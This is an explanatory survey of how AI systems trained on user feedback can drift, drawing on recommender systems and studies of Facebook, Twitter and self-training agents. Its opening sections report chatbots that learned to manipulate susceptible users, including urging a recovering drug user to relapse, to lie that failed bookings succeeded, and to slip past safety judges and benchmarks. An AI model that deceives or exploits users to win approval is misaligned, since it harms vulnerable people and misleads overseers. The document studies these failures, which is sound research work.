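The notes made susceptible users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues in tests where half the users were susceptible. When the only cue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the susceptible users faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.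 Removing words like "gullible" from a chatbot's memory would therefore not necessarily stop it from targeting people.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. When the user was a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and depended heavily on the chatbot, the model told him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. When they changed only his character traits, it planned to warn him about relapse. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, because the researchers instructed the model to keep explaining its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

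### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. The model still learned harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation using a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. The researchers also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These methods often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting.

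In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. The judge used for filtering was shown the failed attempt and instructed that hiding an error counted as deception, yet it missed many of these conversations. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

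Standard tests also missed much of the damage. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often did not change even when every user in training was susceptible. When only 2% were, the trained model scored the same as the original. Such tests use general questions, which lack the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot safe, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the examples had worked.

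A judge that read conversations like those used in training could recognize the overt harm in therapy talk and political questions, but not the subtler steering in the other settings. Outsiders can't easily run this check because they don't have the developer's conversations. A developer who runs it should also check tasks other than the one that caused the problem, because the model consistently lied about bookings after training only on action advice.

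### Are simulated users good enough?

Simulated users, not real people, rated all of these conversations. A language model playing a gambler may be easier to please than a real gambler, and the chatbot may have learned the simulator's quirks, as the agents in *LOGIGEN* did. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful behaviour. That makes the concern more plausible, but real susceptible users would also have to leave ratings and reward the same behaviour often enough for the chatbot to learn it.

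The researchers thought repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and others with human annotators, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests but doesn't establish that the training caused the harm.

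Model size had a complicated effect. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three of the four settings, leaving out bookings, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were susceptible. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its answers to susceptible users were than its answers to others.

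In therapy talk, larger models targeted susceptible users less (the correlation with model size was −0.84). In action advice and political questions, they targeted them more (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the action-advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. To reproduce the negative correlation seen in therapy talk, they also had to remove differences in how susceptible and other users wrote, such as an approval-seeking tone. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

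Safety training explained much of the protection against harmful answers in therapy conversations. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without this training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. The RL method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so a harmful answer that the model rarely gave was unlikely to be among them. Williams and colleagues chose the extremes of 160 conversations, which gives rare answers more chance to influence training. A model's initial behaviour poorly predicted what it would learn. Three of the models showed no targeting at first, but one of them later became worse than two smaller models.

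This follow-up confirms that models can learn to target susceptible users, though they don't always do so. In the two advice settings, models could get higher ratings by asking the user a question, so the ratings did not force them to cause harm. However, the users were again simulated, and the models were small and old by 2026 standards.

Newer models can also exploit what people reveal about themselves. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant and secretly told them to promote the option they would otherwise advise against. One customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. One model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the secret instruction, but when given the instruction, it recommended the voucher, citing "how tight things are right now".

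Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble to promote the company's choice. GPT-6.1-sol was the clearest exception, promoting that choice in at most 2.1% of its replies. The study shows that many models were already able to use customers' troubles this way, an ability that training on user ratings could reinforce. But the models' goal came from an instruction, so the study doesn't show that ratings would have taught them to do this.

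An attempt to manipulate someone may also fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore separately measures how often models use manipulative tactics and how much they change people's beliefs and decisions. Its participants were real people in the United States, Britain and India. Testing models this way before and after training on user feedback would provide much of the evidence the simulations lack.

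### Which version of a person's wishes should count?

A system can also win approval by changing what people want, whereas a chatbot that lies about a booking only exploits the user's ignorance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging a healthy diet, she may end up content with habits that would once have horrified her.

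Standard RL assumes that a person's judgement stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. If a_t is the system's action at step t and c_t is the person's state of mind at that time, a system that learns from reactions as they happen tries to maximize

R(a_1, c_1) + R(a_2, c_2) + … + R(a_T, c_T).

Each action can change the person's state of mind, so the system can raise its total score by making the person easier to please. Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. That first theory also turns Bob into a believer, so the system earns 100 points for each later one. After three steps the system has −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, so it gains by converting Bob.

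Using Bob's original wishes throughout would prevent this, but it would cause other problems. If Bob is already a believer when the developer asks, the system will try to keep him that way. Asking again at every update may not help, because Bob will keep giving the same answer. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became.

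Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which wishes a system should serve, and find a problem with each.

| Wishes that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system may gain by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections no longer matter |
| Those the person starts with | The system may prevent a change of mind or make the person unhappy |
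| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person develop better wishes, and may still have harmful influence |
| Those of each moment, with any influence forbidden | The system may be able to do very little |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, remains |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
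| All possible versions, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not fully solve the problem either. If it considers only the next reaction, it no longer has an incentive to convert Bob, but it does have one to show clickbait. Planning further ahead lets it account for the trust that clickbait destroys, but also lets it gain from slower kinds of influence.

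We can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. If Bob had expected to hate opera and came to love it, many people would approve of the system that introduced him to it. Similarly, a request to bring back GPT-4o looks the same whether it comes from sound judgement or dependence.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between systems so cautious that they often do nothing and systems that rely on a debatable judgement about what influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem. Some cases are also much easier than Alice's. Almost any version of a traveller would want to know that their flight was never booked, so a developer can forbid a system from lying about it without first deciding which version's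 preferences should count.

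## Recommender systems and other systems that change the people they learn from

A recommender system shows content to millions of people, trains on their reactions and shows them more. If the content changes what they like, the next version learns tastes that the previous version helped to form. This can happen even if nobody lies to the system or attacks it. Companies have run recommender systems long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects, but comparable studies of chatbots have only just begun.

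### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast they trusted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this argument in their survey *Performative Prediction* and point out that acting on a prediction can make it either more or less likely to come true. When a video service predicts that a viewer will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and fills the road.

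Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) had worked out the mathematics for machine learning in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. The term means prediction that changes the outcomes it is trying to predict. As in the first section, D(θ) stands for the data that people produce when they meet model θ. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, or error, of model θ on an example Z. Retraining then means

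θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) on data from D(θ_t).

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, because it already has the lowest loss on that data. A model is at an optimal point if no other model would have a lower loss after release, with each model's loss measured on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles at a single stable point if

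ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1.

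Suppose that θ is a system's prediction of how much political content people want. Seeing more of it increases their appetite, so their average taste is 1 + εθ. For squared error, (taste − θ)², γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is ε = 1. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average taste, and each round of retraining therefore gives

θ_{t+1} = 1 + εθ_t.

With ε = 0.5, a system that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. With ε = 1.5, it moves to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and keeps growing. A real system would eventually stop, but only because people's appetites have a limit.

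The system that settles at 2 predicts well, so its developer could collect fresh data, retrain the model and find nothing to correct. Yet the system has moved the average taste from 1 to 2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data are always consistent with the model.

The theory ignores people's memories because D(θ) depends only on the current model. In the example, tastes would return to 1 as soon as the developer set θ back to 0, but people who have spent a year acquiring a taste may keep it. The condition guarantees that retraining will settle when ε is small, but doesn't show that it will fail whenever ε is large. The proof needs a loss with steady curvature, which large neural networks generally lack. Later researchers have relaxed this requirement by measuring sensitivity to a model's predictions instead of its weights.

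Some systems' predictions never settle because people do the opposite of what the model predicts. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. The prediction then switches between 1 and 0 each time the model is retrained, like a traffic service that keeps sending everyone to the road that was empty yesterday.

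### Learning and steering

In the example about political content, the stable and optimal points are the same as long as the spread of people's tastes around the average doesn't change. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which the two points differ, using a biased coin, and it works equally well with clicks in place of coin flips.

Suppose viewers click on one kind of video with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ and on another kind with probability 0.5 − μ − εθ, while the system predicts 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. The system's stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and its optimal point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, viewers would click on the first kind 60% of the time without any influence from the system. At the stable point, the system predicts 63.3%, which is how often they click. At the optimal point, it predicts 70%, but they click 65% of the time.

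The optimal system is therefore wrong about its viewers, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2300 compared with 0.2322. Its exaggerated prediction pushes people towards clicking on one kind of video and ignoring the other, which makes them easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünne​r call the two ways of reducing error learning and steering. Ordinary retraining reduces error only by learning, and any change in people is a side effect. A method that searches for the optimal point may also steer people, since that can reduce error. This search is difficult because developers can't tell from data gathered under one model how people would respond to another. They have to try different models on people, as companies do in A/B tests. The search also gains little when ε is small, because the two points then lie close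 together, as Perdomo and colleagues proved.

A company's ability to steer its users depends on its market position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change a company could cause in its users by choosing among a given set of actions. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalizing predictions increases it. Two companies with interchangeable services have none in that model. But people with years of history on one service can't switch to another so easily.

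### Strong influence and stable signals

When a system has a strong influence on people, it might seem that retraining could only amplify its own past choices. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that this need not happen if something in people's responses does not depend on the model. Suppose the average response to an item is

a·q + k·f_t,

where q is the item's quality, f_t is the system's current prediction for it, and a and k are the strengths of the two influences. The developer adds a penalty of size δ on large predictions, which engineers call regularization. Each round of retraining then gives

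f_{t+1} = (a·q + k·f_t)/(1 + δ).

If k is positive, the predictions settle whenever 1 + δ is greater than k, and each item's final prediction is the same multiple of its quality, q. A large enough penalty therefore makes the system eventually rank items by quality, however strong the feedback. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round has the same effect, unless the system starts with predictions exactly opposed to quality.

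In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on an item's place in the ranking and 10% on its quality. If two videos have qualities of 3 and 1, and the system starts with its predictions for them swapped, the better video takes the lead after seven rounds with a = 0.1, k = 0.9 and no penalty.

The result covers the order of items but not the size of the predictions or the strength of people's tastes. In the example about political content, when ε = 1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 stops the runaway growth and the system's prediction settles at 2. People's average taste is then 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, which is four times its starting value and twice what the system predicts.

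Even the order can be wrong if some items benefit more from promotion than others. Let a = 1 with no penalty, and suppose that a careful video has a quality of 1.2 and gains nothing from promotion (k = 0), while a sensational one has a quality of 1 and a k of 0.5. Their predictions settle at 1.2 and 2, so the worse video comes first. Hardt's equations for varying feedback cover this case. The quality q can be anything about an item that attracts people regardless of the model, including an insult to a group they already dislike.

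The theory also offers a way to measure a system's influence. If q and k stay constant, three successive versions of the system are enough to calculate k, the strength of the feedback. In the runaway example, the system moved from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75. The steps were 1.5 and 2.25, and dividing the second by the first gives a k of 1.5. On a real service, the news, the season and the users also change between versions, and Hardt shows that this simple calculation then fails.

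### Learners that gain by changing their audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a training method will teach a system to improve its score by steering its users. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that a system's behaviour causes in its own data. The change may be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. It is a problem when a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks raises its score by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

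A system has an incentive to make its users more predictable whenever that would raise its score. Whether it learns to do so depends on the training method. If training scores each prediction only by the click that follows, the later benefit of a more predictable audience has no effect, and the system does not learn to act on the incentive. A different training method can lead the system to act on it, even if the score stays the same.

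Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In one, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for each. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. In the other, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating added a whole point to the next round. Constant cooperation therefore earned more than constant defection, but the training took only the current round into account, so a learner with no hidden incentive to follow should have defected.

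Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed. Those that happened to sacrifice a little now for an easier future were doing better by the time they were compared, so they were copied. Selecting more often also made failure more common.

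Q-learning, a standard method that estimates what each action earns, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any population to select from. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of what cooperating earns therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing a topic in the top position made readers more interested in it, and readers were more likely to come back if they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, but its readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Typically only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training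 only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and caused less below that level. Because the researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, the experiment compares training methods but doesn't measure how much real news services change people.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This returned behaviour in the two small tests to near normal, although with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

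Developers who use A/B tests to choose between versions of a system may be running a slow form of population-based training. If OpenAI chose its April 2025 update partly because it made people more likely to return, that choice could have favoured effects on users that took days to build up, even if training had rewarded only individual answers.

### When a system decides what it sees

A system can learn something false without changing anyone, if its decisions determine which data it collects. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers, and the officers then record the crime they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a district and each ball for a recorded crime. Every day the software draws a ball, sends an officer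 to the matching district and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

When two districts have the same crime rate, the model does not learn this. If the records start with one crime in each district, every possible split of police time is equally likely in the long run, and which one occurs depends on early chance events. If one district has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, all the police eventually go to the second district. By the researchers' standard, a fair allocation would match each district's share of crime, about 48% and 52%.

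The researchers then ran the simulation with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, comparing the district with the most recorded incidents to the next busiest. The busiest district should have received 56.7% of the police, but it ended up with all of them. Including crimes that residents report reduces this error, because those reports don't depend on where the officers are. By the researchers' formula, giving reported and discovered crime equal weight lowers the busiest district's share to about 60%. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

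Ensign and colleagues found a simple correction. If the police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and others used, the predictions then varied around the correct rates instead of drifting away from them. These results all come from models, not from police records made while the software was in use. The models also leave out the possibility that patrols deter crime, which would make the predictions partly self-defeating.

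Users can't click on a video that a recommender never shows or rate an answer that a chatbot never gives, so neither system gets that feedback. Survey statisticians deal with a similar problem by giving more weight to people they were less likely to sample. A developer can weight feedback in the same way, but only if the software records how likely it was to show each item, and only for items that had some chance of appearing.

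### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts for each user. In January 2018 the company announced that it would favour posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described the new goal as "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" in a post that Fortune (2018) quotes.

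Before choosing this measure, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to an internal note described by the news site KVIA. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook also had a commercial motive. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, which worried the company.

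Facebook measured a post's success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, four significant comments were worth 120 points, more than 100 likes. A comment from someone furious with the author counted as much as one from an admirer.

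The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reports that Facebook had given emoji reactions five times the weight of likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the report singles out anger even though the same weight applied to all five new reactions, including love. The objection is correct, but equal weights can still favour anger if angry posts get more reactions.

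The change partly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and daily use had mostly improved. According to one internal memo, people considered content from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had gotten worse.

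Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post listed things that white people were supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

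BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. Better evidence comes from Facebook's attempts to undo part of the change. The ranking formula had boosted posts that were predicted to draw shares or comments from long chains of people. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a similar step elsewhere, but would not adopt it if it significantly reduced Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions. The company began expanding such tests in August 2021.

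A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the documents do give reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that the change altered what publishers and parties chose to produce.

This kind of influence is hard to find with an A/B test, because both groups of users see posts by the same publishers. If the publishers all become angrier, both groups get angrier posts and the comparison shows no difference. In the notation of performative prediction, D(θ) includes both the people who write the posts and the people who read them.

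### What Twitter's ranking selected

Outsiders can measure what a ranking system selects by comparing its choices with a simpler feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in a random order, without seeing the original feeds.

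Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted reactions such as whether people would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. The table shows how ratings of the tweets it selected differed from ratings of the latest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings of the latest tweets were spread.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
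| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows distinguish what people react to from what they say they want. Judged by what participants said they wanted, the ranking was slightly better than the latest tweets overall, but worse for political tweets. Earlier research found that emotional posts get more engagement, which might only mean that people follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues largely ruled this out, since both sets of tweets reflected the same choices about whom to follow, and participants also rated the tweets one by one. They had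 registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, and GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings of the tweets' content.

The researchers took each person's roughly 20 tweets and picked the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. Twitter has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so either method could work differently if Twitter used it.

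The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and they answered questions about the tweets they saw, which most people don't do when scrolling. The study also covers a short period. Over longer periods, ranking influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, so the chronological feed already reflects some of the effects of ranking. The comparison may therefore understate Twitter's total influence.

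### The dispute about radicalization

The claim that recommender systems turn people into extremists is much stronger than the claim that they show people angrier tweets. The best-known version is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" towards ever more extreme videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarize, found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites, which suggests that many viewers were already looking for such material. Recommendations may still have introduced some of them to it earlier, since a subscription can itself begin with a recommendation.

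Guess and others ran the most direct test of lasting political effects in 2023. They found that the ranking systems of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on people's feelings towards the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, so both results can be true, since a tweet may annoy someone briefly without changing how they feel a month later.

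The experiment by Guess and others weakens the claim that ranking quickly makes individuals more hostile. Like Facebook's A/B tests, it changed the feeds of only some users, so it could not show how ranking affects what politicians and publishers write for everyone. It also lasted only three months, while people use these services for years.

Researchers have found better evidence of changes in what people say. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which people who got approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. People also adapted to what was normal in their network. So people who post can learn from feedback much as the ranking system does. However, the study measured how much outrage they expressed, not how angry they felt.

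Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. In a study of adolescents that Li and colleagues also cite, social media use was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A developer who notices that a recommender has narrowed what people see can't assume that adding opposing views will undo the effect, because other research found that seeing such views sometimes increases polarization.

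### How chatbots differ from feeds

Li, Jiang and Liu compare the two technologies step by step. The table is adapted from their comparison.

| Step | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Clicks, follows, reactions, time spent on a post | Requests, corrections, personal disclosures, return visits |
| Infer | Probable interests | Goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Adapt | Which posts to show, and in what order | Wording, explanations, questions and advice |
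| Influence | Exposure to posts and to other people's reactions | Reassurance, recommendations and answers to objections |
| Update | New ranking signals and new choices by the user | New context or memory, and the user's next request |

Li and colleagues suggest four reasons why the feedback loop may be tighter in a chatbot than in a feed. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new argument for one person. A click shows little about why somebody liked something, but a chatbot's user may explain why, or mention a fear. If the chatbot has a memory, it can carry a mistaken assumption from one conversation to the next. Because people use the same assistant for work, shopping and personal troubles, what it infers in one area can affect its advice in another. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not measured which technology influences people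 more.

Their comparison covers chatbots whose weights never change. If the developer also trains a shared model on conversations, people influenced by one version help shape the next version, which everyone then uses. Performative prediction describes this situation.

The Facebook case applies less directly to chatbots. Much of the trouble there came from publishers and political parties competing for attention, and a chatbot that writes its own answers does not depend on them in the same way. A chatbot that searches the web is more exposed to this problem, since people can write pages to influence its answers.

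Developers are also building language models into recommenders to describe users, invent extra training examples or rank items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated such systems over repeated cycles, adding each cycle's recommendations to the next cycle's training data. Popular items gained a growing advantage, and different groups of users saw increasingly different things. In the standard set-up, the simulated users accepted every recommendation. This helps expose the software's own biases, but it exaggerates the system's influence because real people ignore most recommendations.

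Experiments on how chatbots change people over weeks have had mixed results. Li and colleagues report that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with their real social interactions. Another study found that AI companions relieved loneliness for a while after each use. In the month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the randomly assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to people's outcomes. None of these results shows what happens when a developer trains a new version on people whom the previous version has changed.

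Outsiders will find a chatbot harder to study than a feed. For their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues collected public tweets, which anybody could read and compare. A conversation with a chatbot is usually visible only to the user and the company, and a reviewer who sees one reply without the earlier conversations may find nothing wrong with it. A similar audit of a chatbot would need people to hand over months of private conversations and any notes the chatbot had kept about them.

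## How small errors grow and spread over repeated updates

A small error that may do little harm in a model trained once can grow in a system that keeps learning from its users, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. If a failed attempt is mistaken for a success, training makes the model more likely to fail in the same way, which produces more failures that can be mistaken for successes. Errors can also spread. The same weights serve every task and every user, so a habit that training rewards in one setting can appear in others.

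### How a decline can feed itself

Suppose a model succeeds at a share s of its tasks, and a judge picks the attempts it will train on. The judge accepts a share a of the successes and also, by mistake, a share b of the failures. The share of failures among the lessons is then

F = b(1 − s) / (a·s + b(1 − s)).

A fairly strict judge might accept half of the model's successes (a = 0.5) and 5% of its failures (b = 0.05). When the model succeeds 60% of the time, 6% of its lessons are failures. This share rises to 47% if the success rate drops to 10%, and to 83% if it drops to 2%. The judge's error rates stay the same, but more of the attempts it sees are failures, so failures make up more of what it accepts.

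The longest test of such a loop is Sirisilp Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, in which a small language model worked by day and trained every night on its own work. Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose the lessons. Training used these and a store of recent lessons to adjust an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. Regular exams on 50 other requests gave a score from 0 to 100.

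The lives in the first experiment differed mainly in who or what chose the lessons.

| What decided the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's comments | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

Self-judging worked well at first. After a week, the models that judged themselves averaged 55 without the user's comments and 45 with them, compared with 62 for those that trained on true outcomes. All the self-judging models then declined. Five more models that judged themselves with the help of comments ran for a year. They averaged 52 around day 6, 15 on day 14 and 5 at the end, when three of them scored 0. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning did not prevent the decline.

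Kongsilp suspects that bad lessons are the cause, because 17–47% of the lessons that self-judging models accepted were failures. But the self-judging models with the most failed lessons did not clearly do worst. The comparison with models trained on true outcomes is also imperfect, because only the self-judging models got a second try at attempts they had judged bad.

Training on true outcomes taught the model a simple skill, which was to buy something before it ran out of steps. The model did this in only 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Models that collapsed had lost this skill and stopped buying.

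### When politeness passes for praise

Kongsilp built a separate judge so that the model would not grade its own work. The judge was a second small model that read only the user's reaction and never changed during a life. It did fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to every result. Real people are often polite about failure, so Kongsilp next simulated users with different temperaments and trained the judge on a wider range of reactions.

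Three of the five lives with this judge collapsed after the first night. In one, a shopper had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Each of the three models trained on one to three attempts like this that night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, and 96–100% of all the attempts they trained on were failures. The other two lives reached scores of 55 and 57. A collapsed life resembles a stable point in performative prediction, because training the model on its own output doesn't change its behavior.

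Kongsilp then rebuilt the judge to check first whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the new judge mistook 1.0% of goodbyes and polite complaints for approval, down from 15.8% with the earlier version. This test was generous because Kongsilp had already seen those failures and had put an example almost identical to the loafers reply into the guide for labelling the judge's training data. With the new judge, four of five lives scored 53–60 after two weeks. The fifth learned from a single polite goodbye on its first night, fell to 0 and kept replaying its bad lessons for 60 days.

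Across 97 two-week lives, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that more failed lessons always went with a lower score. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the models trained on true outcomes, which had no failed lessons. It is also partly circular because, as the formula for F shows, a model that is already failing produces more failures to learn from, whatever started its decline.

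The first night gives better evidence, because all the models began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives in which a separate judge read the shoppers' reactions, seven included a failure among the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that model never learned anything. The models trained on at most six lessons that night, so one failure could be a large part of the data. One bad lesson would have less effect on a service with millions of users, but an assistant that trains on one person's reactions might be just as exposed.

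### Why good lessons faded

The four surviving lives lost their gains. Their scores fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, no better than self-judging models, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. The strict judge accepted about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the models that trained on true outcomes.

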